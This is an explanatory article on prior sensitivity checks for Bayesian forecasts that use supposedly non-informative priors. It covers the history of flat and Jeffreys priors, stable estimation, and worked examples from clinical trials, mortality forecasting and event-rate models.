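# Prior sensitivity checks for Bayesian forecasts that use supposedly non-informative priors

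## What is a non-informative prior, and why is the name disputed?

A Bayesian forecast starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for some unknown quantity. The analyst updates the prior with data and uses the result to predict what will happen next. Analysts who have little outside knowledge, or who want to keep their own opinions out of the result, often choose a prior that they call non-informative. According to the 2025 guide *Ten quick tips to get you started with Bayesian statistics*, most analysts do this even when they have earlier studies or expert opinion to draw on. Such a prior can still change the forecast. The usual way to find out whether it does is a prior sensitivity check, in which the analyst refits the model with a different prior, often with its settings changed by a factor of ten or more, and compares the two forecasts.

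### A forecast from ten patients

Suppose a new treatment has worked for seven of its first ten patients, and a clinic wants to know the chance that it will work for the eleventh. The unknown long-run success rate is θ (theta). The prior is a distribution over values of θ from 0 to 1, which the analyst fixes before using the ten results. The simplest choice is the uniform distribution, which has the same density everywhere. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of θ. Here it equals 120 × θ⁷ × (1 − θ)³, where 120 is the number of orders in which seven successes and three failures can occur. The likelihood is 27% at θ = 0.7, 12% at 0.5, and under 0.1% at 0.2.

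Bayes' rule multiplies the two together:

posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ (likelihood averaged over the prior)

The posterior is the distribution of θ once the analyst has combined the prior and the data. The divisor is the same for every θ, so it only rescales the curve to total 1. Under the uniform prior, the posterior mean is 8/12, or 67%, which is also the forecast for the eleventh patient. Forecasting more than one patient requires the full predictive distribution, which is the distribution of future data averaged over the posterior. The chance that the treatment works for both of the next two patients is 46%, a little more than 67% squared, because both outcomes depend on the same unknown θ.

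Such exact sums are rarely possible in larger models, so software usually approximates the posterior by simulation. It draws many thousands of values of the unknown quantities in proportion to their posterior probability, then simulates one future from each. The result has a random error, called Monte Carlo error, which shrinks as the number of draws grows.

### The settings of a prior

A hyperparameter is a number that sets the shape of a prior. A uniform prior's hyperparameters are its lower and upper limits. For a success rate θ, statisticians often use the beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution from 0 to 1. After s successes and f failures, the posterior is beta(a + s, b + f), so a and b work like counts of earlier successes and failures.

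Quantities that can take any positive value, such as an accident rate, often get a gamma(a, b) prior, with shape a, rate b, mean a/b and variance a/b². Gamma(0.001, 0.001) therefore has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1,000. Analysts also use gamma priors for the precision of a measurement, which is one divided by its variance. A gamma prior on the precision is equivalent to an inverse-gamma prior on the variance. The BUGS Book's *Prior distributions*, a chapter from the handbook for a widely used Bayesian simulation program, treats a gamma(a, b) prior on a precision as worth about 2a imaginary observations. Gamma(0.001, 0.001) is then worth about 0.002 observations, which helps explain why people regard it as harmless. *Optimal Designs in Multicomponent Stress Strength Reliability* (2026), a paper on component testing, sets gamma hyperparameters even lower, to 0.00001, as part of a prior meant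 to keep its estimates objective.

A proper prior has a total probability of 1. An improper prior has an infinite total, as a uniform distribution over the whole number line does, however small its density. Improper priors often still give a usable posterior, because multiplying by the likelihood can make the total finite, but not always. J. B. S. Haldane's 1932 prior for a proportion, beta(0, 0), gives a proper posterior after seven successes in ten trials but not after ten in ten, as Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008) point out in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*. BUGS accepts almost no improper priors, so its users approximate them with distributions that the handbook describes as "only just proper".

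If ten hospitals adopt the treatment and each has its own success rate, a hierarchical model treats the ten rates as draws from a common distribution, and the analyst also estimates the spread of that distribution. The spread needs its own prior, and the data often contain little evidence about it.

### The flat prior of Bayes and Laplace

The idea of a neutral prior is as old as Bayesian inference. In 1763 Richard Price sent the Royal Society *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, a paper by his late friend Thomas Bayes. Bayes imagines throwing a ball onto a level table and drawing a line through the point where it stops. He then throws a second ball many times and counts how often it lands on a given side of the line. The position of the line sets the chance that the second ball lands on that side. Because the first ball is equally likely to stop anywhere on the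 table, that chance has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

Few real problems come with such a table. According to Price's letter, Bayes at first assumed a uniform prior for any unknown event, then worried that not everybody would find this reasonable. So he moved the assumption from the mathematics to a separate remark, the scholium, and argued for it there. He reasoned that if we know nothing about an event, we have no grounds to expect one number of successes in n trials more than another. Each of the n + 1 possible counts should then have probability 1/(n + 1), which is what a uniform prior on the chance of success gives.

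Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the same prior independently in a 1774 memoir. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, considers the memoir the first widely read account of reasoning from data back to causes. Laplace defined probability by counting equally possible cases, meaning cases whose existence we are equally uncertain about. The underlying rule is that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour one over another. *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history, credits Johannes von Kries with naming this rule the "principle of insufficient reason" in 1886 and John Maynard Keynes with naming it the "principle of indifference" in 1921.

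### Flat on which scale?

The principle gives a single answer for the six faces of a die, but for a continuous quantity the answer depends on how one expresses the quantity. The BUGS Book gives an example.

Someone who knows nothing about a coin's chance of heads, θ, presumably also knows nothing about its chance of landing heads twice in a row, ψ = θ². But a uniform prior on θ does not give a uniform prior on ψ. Since ψ is below a number t exactly when θ is below √t, the probability that ψ is below t is √t, and differentiating gives ψ the density 1/(2√ψ). This density is 5 at ψ = 0.01 and only 0.5 at ψ = 1. It puts half of the probability below ψ = 0.25, where a uniform prior on ψ would put a quarter.

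Putting the uniform prior on ψ instead of θ changes forecasts. Before any toss, a uniform prior on θ implies a probability of 1/3 for two heads in a row, while a uniform prior on ψ implies 1/2. After seven heads in ten tosses, the probabilities that the next two tosses are both heads become 46% and 49%.

Ronald Fisher made this dependence on scale his objection to Bayes in 1922. Aldrich (2008), in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*, also reports a reply by A. W. F. Edwards and Stephen Stigler, who hold that the objection does not apply to Bayes's scholium. Bayes's indifference concerns the number of successes, which is the same whether we describe the coin by θ or by ψ. Their reply is mathematically correct. If all counts are equally probable for every n, then the chance of n successes in n trials must be 1/(n + 1). That chance is the average of θⁿ, and only the uniform distribution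 on θ has those averages. But treating all counts as equally probable is a substantive opinion about coins. A person who thought the four possible sequences of two tosses equally probable would put the chance of two heads at 1/4 rather than 1/3. The argument also does not apply directly to an accident rate or a variance, where there is no fixed number of trials.

### Jeffreys's rule

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, wanted a recipe that would give equivalent priors on every scale. He set it out in a 1946 paper, *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, and in his book *Theory of Probability*:

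p(θ) ∝ √I(θ), where I(θ) = −E[d² log p(Y | θ) / dθ²]

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", Y is the data, and E is an average over the data that θ would produce. The Fisher information, I(θ), measures how sharply the likelihood curves at θ, and so how well the data can distinguish θ from nearby values. If we re-express θ as ψ, the information is multiplied by |dθ/dψ|² and its square root by |dθ/dψ|. Any probability density is also multiplied by |dθ/dψ| under this change of scale. Applying the rule to θ and converting the result to ψ therefore gives the same prior as applying the rule to ψ directly.

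For a proportion θ, the information from each trial is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and Jeffreys' rule gives beta(½, ½), a U-shaped curve with density 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))). The chance of two heads in a row is then 3/8 on either scale. For the mean of a normal distribution, the rule gives a flat prior over the whole number line. For a precision τ (tau), it gives 1/τ, which is flat on a logarithmic scale. The gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior became a popular proper approximation to this improper prior. On the scale of τ itself, the approximation is far from flat. More than 99% of its probability lies below 1, even though its mean is 1.

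Jeffreys solved the problem of scale, at least for one unknown at a time, but it is less clear that the resulting prior represents ignorance. The Fisher information depends on the design of the experiment, so an analyst who plans ten tosses and one who plans to toss until the third tail get different Jeffreys priors for the same coin. With many unknowns, the rule can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose a laboratory measures fifty objects twice each, with an instrument whose error has unknown standard deviation σ. Applied to all fifty true values and σ together, the rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ⁵¹, and the estimated error variance is about half its true size on average. Jeffreys saw the difficulty and, as Robert and colleagues recount, used 1/σ instead of his own rule in such cases.

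### The quarrel over the word

Many introductions still take "non-informative" at face value. *Navigating the Bayes maze*, a 2024 tutorial for psychologists, explains that flat priors reflect ignorance about the quantity in question. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, also from 2024, defines a non-informative prior as one with no preference for any specific value. Yet it goes on to list four beta distributions that could all count as non-informative for a success rate. Applied to the treatment that worked for seven patients in ten, they give these results:

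| Prior | Prior probability of a success rate below 1% or above 99% | Forecast: next patient | Forecast: both of the next two |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta(1, 1) | 2% | 66.7% | 46% |
| beta(½, ½) | 13% | 68.2% | 48% |
| beta(⅓, ⅓) | 24% | 68.8% | 49% |
| beta(0.001, 0.001) | 99.5% | 70.0% | 51% |

The forecasts are close together even though the priors are very different. Under beta(0.001, 0.001), the analyst begins almost certain that the treatment either hardly ever works or hardly ever fails, which is a strong opinion that few doctors would hold.

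The same thing happens with wide normal priors. A 2013 paper on combining clinical trials, *Modelling heterogeneity variances in multiple treatment comparison meta-analysis*, gives as its example of a non-informative prior a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10,000 for a log odds ratio, a standard measure of how much a treatment changes the odds of an outcome. Under that prior, there is a 92% probability that the treatment multiplies or divides the odds by more than 22,000, which no drug does. The prior usually does no harm in practice, because trial data typically confine the log odds ratio to a narrow range near zero, where the prior is almost flat. Its harmlessness therefore depends on the data as well as the prior, and the same prior could be a poor choice when data are very sparse.

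The name is disputed partly because "information" has two meanings here. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026), which surveys statistics textbooks, found only one that defines prior information. That book, by James Berger (1985), defines it as information about the unknown quantity from sources other than the investigation itself. A prior can contain no information in this sense and still have a large effect on the answer. Defenders of the name tend to use "information" in Berger's sense, while critics tend to mean the prior's effect on the answer.

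Critics of the name have the stronger case. The BUGS Book calls the term misleading because every prior contains some information, and recommends "vague" or "diffuse" instead. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, made the same point in a comment published in *U-Phil* (2013), and added that in many applied problems he would not want a non-informative prior even if he could have one. The astronomer David Kipping also prefers "diffuse" in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026). Berger favours "objective", for reasons he describes as practical and sociological. "Vague" has the advantage of describing only the shape of the distribution, not its influence, though José Bernardo and Adrian Smith complained in their textbook that "vague is itself much too vague an idea to be useful". In a *Rejoinder* (2009) to their critics,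 Robert and his co-authors saw no end to the debate over such priors and no reason to expect that statisticians would ever agree on one.

### What a sensitivity check asks

Analysts can run a sensitivity check before this dispute is settled. The check tests only whether replacing the base prior (the one used in the main analysis) with an equally defensible one changes the forecast enough to matter to the people who will use it.

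In *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors*, Kamary and Robert (2014) used data on 200 Swiss banknotes to fit a model that predicts from a note's length whether it is genuine or counterfeit. They gave both coefficients a normal prior centred on zero and varied its standard deviation. The estimated effect of length was −0.016 with a standard deviation of 10, −0.64 with 100, and −1.11 with 900, which is close to the −1.09 estimated without a prior. An extra unit of length therefore leaves the odds almost unchanged when the standard deviation is 10, but cuts them to a third when it is 900. A standard deviation of 10 is too narrow here because the notes are over 200 units long, so the model needs an intercept (its constant term) of about 233 to fit them, and the prior makes such a value extremely improbable.

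Kamary and Robert nevertheless meant their paper to reassure readers, in answer to a 2012 critique by Seaman and colleagues. Their estimates under a flat prior, Jeffreys's prior, and a normal prior scaled to the measurements all fell between −1.10 and −1.11. The reassurance is fair for those three priors, none of which depends on an arbitrary guess at the size of the coefficients. But an analyst who had picked 10 or 25 as a suitably large standard deviation would have got a very different answer, and would have learned this only by refitting the model with a different number.

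## When do the data outweigh the prior?

In the banknote model, the estimate stopped changing once the prior was wide enough. The width needed depends on how precisely the data measure the unknown quantity. For normal distributions, a formula gives the exact relationship.

### An average weighted by precision

Suppose the data give an estimate y of an unknown quantity θ, with a normal error of standard deviation s. If y is the mean of n measurements that each have standard deviation σ, then s² = σ²/n. The prior for θ is normal with mean m and standard deviation v. Apart from constants, the likelihood is exp(−(y − θ)²/2s²) and the prior is exp(−(θ − m)²/2v²). Multiplying them adds the exponents, and collecting the terms in θ gives

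−½ [θ²(1/s² + 1/v²) − 2θ(y/s² + m/v²)]

plus a constant. This is the exponent of another normal distribution, with

posterior precision = 1/s² + 1/v²

posterior mean = (y/s² + m/v²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/v²)

The posterior precision is the sum of the prior's precision and the data's, and the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the data's estimate, weighted by those precisions. The prior's share of the weight is s²/(s² + v²), which is half when the prior is as wide as the error, about 1% when it is ten times as wide, and about 0.01% when it is a hundred times as wide.

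*The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) applies this to a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive respondents than among the other respondents' children, with a standard error of 3.3 points. The table below uses these data with a normal prior centred on zero that becomes ten times wider at each step. The last column adds the estimated difference to the usual human rate of 485 girls per 1,000 births.

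| Prior standard deviation (points) | Weight on the data | Estimated difference (points) | Forecast: girls per 1,000 births to attractive parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09% | 0.007 | 485 |
| 1 | 8.4% | 0.67 | 492 |
| 10 | 90.2% | 7.2 | 557 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 7.99 | 565 |
| 1,000 | 99.999% | 8.00 | 565 |

Once the prior's standard deviation reaches 100 points, widening it further doesn't change the estimate, which already equals the raw survey figure. Like the wide prior on a log odds ratio, this prior is absurd as an opinion but doesn't harm the result. It gives a 32% chance that two probabilities differ by more than 100 points, which is impossible.

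The forecast is stable but bad. The proportion of girls hardly varies between human populations, and Gelman and colleagues regard a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points as a fair summary of what is known. With a looser prior of 0.5 points, the data would need a standard error of 0.5 points to carry as much weight as the prior, and that would take about 130,000 respondents. Three thousand would be plenty to detect a real difference of 5 points or more.

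The formula also shows why the centre of a prior matters. The prior moves the estimate by its share of the weight times the distance between m and y. That distance was large for the intercept of the banknote model, so even a small weight on the prior moved the estimate a long way.

### Stable estimation

Real priors and likelihoods are seldom exactly normal. The statistician Leonard Savage (1962) explained the general condition for data to outweigh a prior with the example of weighing a potato. Someone holding a potato may have only a vague opinion of its weight. But if told that it weighs either 146 or 147 grams, they would probably bet on either at close to even odds, so their prior density is almost the same at both weights. Savage supposes that the density varies by at most a few percent within any 10-gram interval between 100 and 300 grams, and is nowhere more than about 1,000 times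 its lowest value in that range. The person then weighs the potato on a balance whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and the balance reads 174.3 grams.

The likelihood is almost zero more than 5 grams from the reading, and the prior is nearly constant within those 5 grams. The posterior is therefore close to a normal distribution with mean 174.3 and standard deviation 1, whatever the prior's exact shape. Savage's two conditions are enough to bound the error. Less than a millionth of the likelihood's area lies beyond 5 grams, so even if the prior is 1,000 times higher there, the posterior probability of that region is under 0.1%. If the prior varies by at most 5% within 5 grams of the reading, the posterior density there is within about 5% of the normal curve.

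Savage, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman developed this idea in 1963 as the principle of stable estimation. An analyst may replace the true prior with a uniform one if some interval contains nearly all of the likelihood, and the prior is nearly constant inside that interval and not enormously higher anywhere outside it. Savage showed that these assumptions can fail when someone weighs a potato that is probably the one they weighed yesterday, because their prior then has a sharp peak. If the peak is close to today's reading, the prior is not flat inside the interval. If the peak is 4 or 5 grams away, the prior is far higher outside the interval than inside.

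This justification for a flat prior differs from the one Jeffreys offered. Savage thought that a uniform distribution over the whole number line "does not really represent the initial opinion of anybody", but he accepted it as an approximation that suits some datasets and not others.

Even when the approximation holds, some forecasts can still be sensitive to the prior. Kadane and Chuang (1976), in *Stable Decision Problems*, point out that stable estimation requires only that the possible posterior densities be close to each other. Their example moves a share 1/n of a distribution's probability to the value n. If n is 1,000 and the original mean is near zero, the mean rises by about 1, although no probability changes by more than 0.1 percentage points. A forecast of an average cost can therefore depend on a remote tail that barely affects the median. Kadane and Chuang proved that this instability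 disappears when the loss from a wrong decision is bounded and varies smoothly with the unknown quantity.

### When the data and the prior conflict

The weights in the precision formula don't depend on how surprising the data are. Hill (1989), in *A Theory of Bayesian Data Analysis*, gives an example where this is hard to accept. On a December day that feels like 60 degrees Fahrenheit, a bank's thermometer, usually accurate to within a few degrees, reads 25. With a normal prior of standard deviation 10 and a normal error of standard deviation 3, the formula gives a posterior mean of 28 degrees. Hill expects most people to trust their own judgement and suspect the thermometer.

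Whether the data or the prior prevails depends on the tails of the distributions. Hill proved that only three things can happen as the reading becomes more extreme. The posterior may settle around the reading, as it does with normal errors and a Cauchy prior (a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails). It may return to the prior, as it does when large errors are more believable than extreme temperatures. Or it may do neither, as when both distributions are normal. So two vague priors of similar width can give the same forecast from ordinary data but very different forecasts from surprising data.

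### Why a large dataset may not be enough

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that, given a fixed set of parameters and some technical conditions, the influence of the prior fades as observations accumulate. Gelman and colleagues think analysts find this too reassuring. People with more data tend to ask finer questions and fit larger models, so the information about each parameter may remain small.

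Savage gives an example with 200 observations from a double exponential distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at its median. Suppose 100 observations fall below −1 and the other 100 above +1. The likelihood of a median depends on the sum of its distances to the observations, which is the same for every median between −1 and +1. The data show that the median probably lies in this interval, but only the prior determines where in the interval it is likely to be. Such a sample would be very rare, but it shows that the number of observations does not by itself determine how informative they are.

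Hierarchical models are a common case in which the prior can matter even with a lot of data. Suppose a model covers ten hospitals with 10,000 patients each. The data determine each hospital's success rate almost exactly, but there are only ten rates from which to estimate the spread between hospitals. If the rates are roughly normal, the standard error of the estimated spread is about 24% of its size, and a million more patients at the same hospitals would barely reduce it. The forecast for an eleventh hospital depends on this spread, so it can still be sensitive to the prior on the spread. The spread is even harder to estimate when each group's result is noisy, as in a well-known set of data on coaching in eight schools.

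The prior can also dominate the forecast when all trials succeed or all fail. Gelman and colleagues compare 40 successes in 75 trials with 75 in 75. After 40 successes, beta(1, 1) and beta(0.001, 0.001) both give about a 53% chance of success on the next trial. After 75, the chance of failure is about a thousand times higher under beta(1, 1) than under beta(0.001, 0.001).

### A parameter can move while the forecast stays put, and the reverse

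A kiosk records drinks sales on five days with temperatures of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 degrees Celsius. Sales average 20 crates and rise by 1 crate per degree, and the random error on each day has a standard deviation of 1 crate. An analyst fits a straight line, with a flat prior on the intercept and a normal prior centred on zero for the slope.

| | Slope prior with standard deviation 0.5 | Slope prior with standard deviation 5 |
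|---|---|---|
| Estimated slope (crates per degree) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Intercept (sales at 0 degrees) | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Forecast at 10 degrees | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Forecast at 12 degrees | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| Forecast at 30 degrees | 34.3 | 39.9 |

Within the observed range, the two lines differ by less than 0.6 crates, which is smaller than the ordinary daily error. Both fit the past adequately, but their forecasts for a 30-degree day differ by more than 5 crates. That day is 20 degrees above the average temperature in the data, so the forecast multiplies any uncertainty in the slope by 20.

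Conversely, in the same table, the intercept moves by almost 3 crates while the forecast for a 10-degree day does not change, because the change in slope exactly offsets the change in intercept. Cowan (2010), in *Topics in statistical data analysis for high-energy physics*, uses a straight-line fit to explain that the estimates of the two parameters are correlated, so outside information about the slope also sharpens the estimate of the intercept. An analyst who checks only the intercept could wrongly conclude that the 10-degree forecast is sensitive to the prior.

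Growth curves that level off have the same weakness at the other end. Two S-shaped curves that start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000, still differ by less than 1% after roughly tenfold growth. Early data therefore contain almost no evidence about which ceiling is right, even though the long-run forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

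Gelman and colleagues describe a quantity that varies randomly around a fixed mean with standard deviation σ, and whose correlation with its own past fades at rate κ (kappa). Over a short time h, its expected squared change is 2σ²(1 − e^(−κh)), or roughly 2σ²κh. Frequent measurements over a short period therefore determine the product σ²κ, but not σ² and κ separately. With such data, it is hard to tell a process with σ² = 10 and κ = 0.1 from one with σ² = 100 and κ = 0.01. Given a known current value, forecasts from the two processes have standard deviations of 1.35 and 1.41 one time unit ahead, but 3.2 and 9.3 a hundred units ahead. More measurements within the same period would hardly help, so the prior still determines the width of the long-range forecast.

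### A check on a mortality forecast

*Bayesian mortality forecasting with a Conway–Maxwell–Poisson specification* (Wong and Valdez, 2026) models male deaths in England and Wales at ages 0 to 99 from 1961 to 2002, and projects death rates for the next 19 years. In the model, the variance of a death count is roughly its mean divided by a dispersion parameter, ν (nu). The posterior mean of ν was about 0.237, which makes the variance of a count about 4.2 times its mean, and the posterior variance of ν was about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

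Wong and Valdez used a flat base prior for ν, then tried five gamma priors. The four widest, from gamma(1, 0.01) to gamma(1, 10), gave posteriors that closely resembled the one from the flat prior, while gamma(1, 100) shifted the posterior slightly towards zero.

| Prior for ν | Prior variance | Prior variance ÷ posterior variance | Approximate shift in ν, by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gamma(1, 0.01) | 10,000 | 330 million | under 0.000001 |
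| gamma(1, 0.1) | 100 | 3.3 million | 0.000003 |
| gamma(1, 1) | 1 | 33,000 | 0.00003 |
| gamma(1, 10) | 0.01 | 330 | 0.0003 |
| gamma(1, 100) | 0.0001 | 3.3 | 0.003 |

Wong and Valdez explain the pattern by comparing the variances, which orders the priors correctly but exaggerates the effect of the last one, gamma(1, 100). If that prior were a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the precision formula would give it 23% of the weight and bring ν down to about 0.185. But the density of a gamma(1, b) prior is proportional to e^(−bν), and multiplying a roughly normal likelihood by this factor lowers its mean by b times its variance, which gives the last column. For gamma(1, 100) the shift is 0.003, about half a posterior standard deviation.

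Under a Gamma(1, 100) prior, the probability of a value of 0.237 or more is about one in 20 billion, yet the prior still has only this small effect. As in stable estimation, the effect depends on how steeply the prior changes where the likelihood is concentrated.

The check covered only ν, in the version of the model without effects for year of birth. Lowering ν from 0.237 to 0.234 raises the variance of the death counts around their expected values by about 1%, which would barely change the forecast intervals. The 19-year projection depends far more on the mortality trend, including its yearly drift, how long departures from it last, and the size of its random steps. The data include 4,200 death counts for estimating ν but only 42 yearly values of the trend. Wong and Valdez did not vary the priors on the trend parameters, such as the gamma(1, 0.0001) prior on the precision of the random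 steps. Their check is good evidence that the estimate of ν is stable, but it did not test the forecast.

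## How is the check carried out, step by step?

An analyst can avoid the gap in the mortality check by starting from the forecast and working back to the priors.

*The Importance of Prior Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Statistics* (Depaoli, Winter and Visser, 2020) describes a procedure for psychologists that suits most fields. Before starting, the analyst has to decide which result matters and find every prior in the model. The analyst then chooses the base priors, fits the model, draws up a set of competing priors, refits the model under each one, and reports the original result and the comparison.

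### Choosing the forecast, the priors and the alternatives

The forecast should be a specific number, such as the chance of at least one flood in the next ten years or the kiosk's sales on a 30-degree day. ArviZ's *Prior and likelihood sensitivity checks*, a guide to a Python package for Bayesian analysis, recommends checking predictions directly when the parameters have no meaning of their own, as with the coefficients of a flexible curve. If the predictions are stable, the analyst may be able to ignore the parameters.

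The list of priors should include any software defaults and record what each prior means in the units of the data. In an ArviZ example, a model predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, with the same normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) on every coefficient. Wrist size varies far less between people than waist size, so a one-unit difference in wrist size can go with a much larger difference in body fat. The shared prior is therefore much tighter for the wrist than for the waist, relative to the plausible effects. Rescaling each prior to the spread of its measurement moved the estimated wrist coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86.

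For each prior, the analyst then chooses alternatives of several kinds:

- **Hyperparameters.** Multiply and divide standard deviations, shapes and rates by ten, and perhaps by a hundred.
- **Uniform limits.** Move them outwards and inwards, in case a limit cuts off values that the data support.
- **Family.** Replace a normal prior with a heavier-tailed one of similar width, such as a Cauchy. This matters most when the data are surprising, as with the bank's thermometer.
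- **Scale.** For a standard deviation σ, compare a prior that is flat on σ with one that is flat on log σ. According to the BUGS Book, the two usually give almost the same answer for the spread of observed measurements, and a visible difference means that the data contain little information about σ.

Comparing only vague priors may not be enough, because they can agree with each other while a reasonable sceptical prior leads to a different conclusion. In the GREAT trial, an example in the BUGS Book, 13 of 163 heart-attack patients died after receiving the drug anistreplase, compared with 23 of 148 on placebo. Two different vague priors both gave a 53% reduction in the odds of death. A sceptical prior, centred on no effect and with 95% of its probability between a halving and a doubling of the odds, gave a 31% reduction, with a 95% interval that included no effect.

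The same example shows how to search for the prior at which a conclusion changes. With a normal prior centred on no effect, the 95% interval includes no effect whenever the prior's standard deviation is about 0.925 or less on the log odds scale. A prior that wide still allows the drug to cut the odds of death by 84% or to multiply them by six. Most people would consider such effects implausible, so even a mildly sceptical prior changes the conclusion.

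The alternative priors also have to fit the question. In *bayprior*, a paper introducing software for justifying priors to regulators, Penn (2026) works through an invented cancer trial whose null hypothesis is a 30% response rate. The example's sceptical prior centres on 20%, so it is more pessimistic about the drug than the null hypothesis is.

### Refitting, checking the simulation and reporting

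Each refit uses the same data and likelihood. Most software refits the model by Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each simulated value depends on the one before it. The chain starts at an arbitrary point and takes time to reach the region that holds most of the posterior probability. If the analyst stops it too early, the forecast may reflect the starting point, and a difference between two fits may not be due to their priors.

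Luque and Sosa (2023), in *Bayesian Analysis for Social Science Research*, recommend running several chains from different starting points and discarding the early draws. Trace plots, which show the draws in order, can reveal a chain that is still drifting. The R-hat statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. These checks can detect a failure to converge but cannot prove convergence. The analyst should repeat them for every refit, because a chain that works well under one prior can work badly under another.

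The report should have a table with one row for each prior and a column for the forecast. Depaoli and colleagues insist on keeping the original prior in the main analysis, since replacing it after seeing the comparison would amount to choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. If the priors are vague, they suggest the alternative of presenting results from a range of them as the main analysis. They also advise looking for a coding error if a small shift in a prior changes the result a lot.

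Published analyses often omit the comparison. Depaoli and colleagues cite a review of 25 years of psychology research in which 16.2% of applied Bayesian papers reported a sensitivity analysis. In *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, a review of 37 articles, the figure was 29.7%. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* cites two smaller reviews, with figures of 18% for medical devices and 11.8% for treatment comparisons. Some analysts may have run checks that they did not report. According to Penn, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance in 2026 that calls on companies to show that a trial's conclusions hold under other priors, without prescribing a method.

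### A worked example: counting events

Suppose events such as floods occur independently at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per year. The number of events in t years then has a Poisson distribution with mean λt, and the chance of no events is e^(−λt). An analyst has seen y events in T years and gives λ a gamma(a, b) prior, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). The likelihood is proportional to λ^y × e^(−λT). Their product is proportional to

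λ^(a+y−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ)

which is the shape of a gamma(a + y, b + T) distribution. To forecast, the analyst averages e^(−λt) over this posterior. For any gamma(A, B) distribution, that average is (B/(B + t))^A. Therefore

chance of at least one event in the next t years = 1 − ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^(a+y)

The formula contains *a* only in the sum *a* + *y*, and *b* only in sums with *T*. The prior therefore has the same effect as *a* imaginary events seen over *b* imaginary years. Gamma(0.001, 0.001) is equivalent to a thousandth of an event in about nine hours of observation.

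The table gives the forecast under five priors for three possible 50-year records. The Jeffreys prior for an event rate is proportional to 1/√λ, which corresponds to a = 0.5 and b = 0.

| Prior | 20 events: chance of an event in the next year | 1 event: chance in the next ten years | No events: chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| gamma(0.001, 0.001) | 0.327 | 0.167 | 0.0002 |
| gamma(0.01, 0.01) | 0.327 | 0.168 | 0.002 |
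| gamma(0.1, 0.1) | 0.328 | 0.181 | 0.018 |
| Jeffreys | 0.334 | 0.239 | 0.087 |
| gamma(1, 1) | 0.335 | 0.301 | 0.164 |

After 20 events, a thousandfold increase in both hyperparameters moves the forecast by less than one percentage point, because it raises the total count only from 20.001 to 21. With no events, the total count is a, which comes entirely from the prior. For small a, the forecast is roughly a × ln(60/50), or 0.18a, so a tenfold increase in a raises the forecast about tenfold.

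A gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior on an event rate is strongly informative, like a beta(0.001, 0.001) prior on a success rate. It puts 97% of its probability on rates below one event in ten billion years. Fifty years without an event are consistent with such low rates, and the posterior mean is one event in 50,000 years. A single event in those fifty years would contradict them and raise the forecast probability of at least one event in the next ten years from 0.0002 to 0.167.

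An empty record is not enough to determine which forecast is right. If the rate were 0.06 events a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 50 years, and the chance of an event in the next ten years would be 45%, higher than all five forecasts in the last column. An analyst who has to give a number needs outside information, such as records from similar rivers.

These forecasts come from an exact formula, which avoids the Monte Carlo error that a simulation would add. If an analyst simulated 10,000 futures after the 20-event record and counted those with an event in the next year, the standard error would be about 0.005, so the gap of 0.008 between the first and last priors could be noise. Averaging the probability 1 − e^(−λ) over the same 10,000 draws of λ, instead of counting events, cuts the error to about 0.0006. Counting is even less reliable for the empty record under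 gamma(0.001, 0.001), where 10,000 simulated futures would contain on average about two with an event, and about one simulation in six would contain none.

### One prior at a time, or several together?

The simplest design changes one hyperparameter at a time and leaves the rest at their base values. *Outcome-guided Bayesian Clustering for Disease Subtype Discovery Using High-dimensional Transcriptomic Data* (2021), a study that groups patients by gene activity, did this for four hyperparameters and found no effect on the groups and little effect on which genes were selected. For one hyperparameter, the base value was 2 and the alternatives ranged from 1.1 to 2, so the check covered less than a factor of two, and only below the base value.

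Changing one hyperparameter at a time can miss effects that appear only when several change together. Suppose the kiosk offers a discount only on public holidays. It sells an estimated 10 crates more than usual on those days, with a standard error of 1 crate, but its records cannot separate the effect of the discount from that of the holiday. The model gives each effect its own normal prior centred on zero. The table shows the forecast of extra sales on the next discounted holiday.

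| | Holiday prior with standard deviation 100 | Holiday prior with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount prior with standard deviation 100 | 10.0 crates | 10.0 crates |
| Discount prior with standard deviation 1 | 10.0 crates | 6.7 crates |

The forecast depends on the sum of the two effects, and the prior variance of the sum is the sum of the prior variances. As long as one prior is wide, the sum can match the data, so an analyst who tightened one prior at a time would see no change in the forecast. If both are narrow, the prior variance of the sum is only 2, and by the precision formula a third of the weight goes to the prior's centre of zero.

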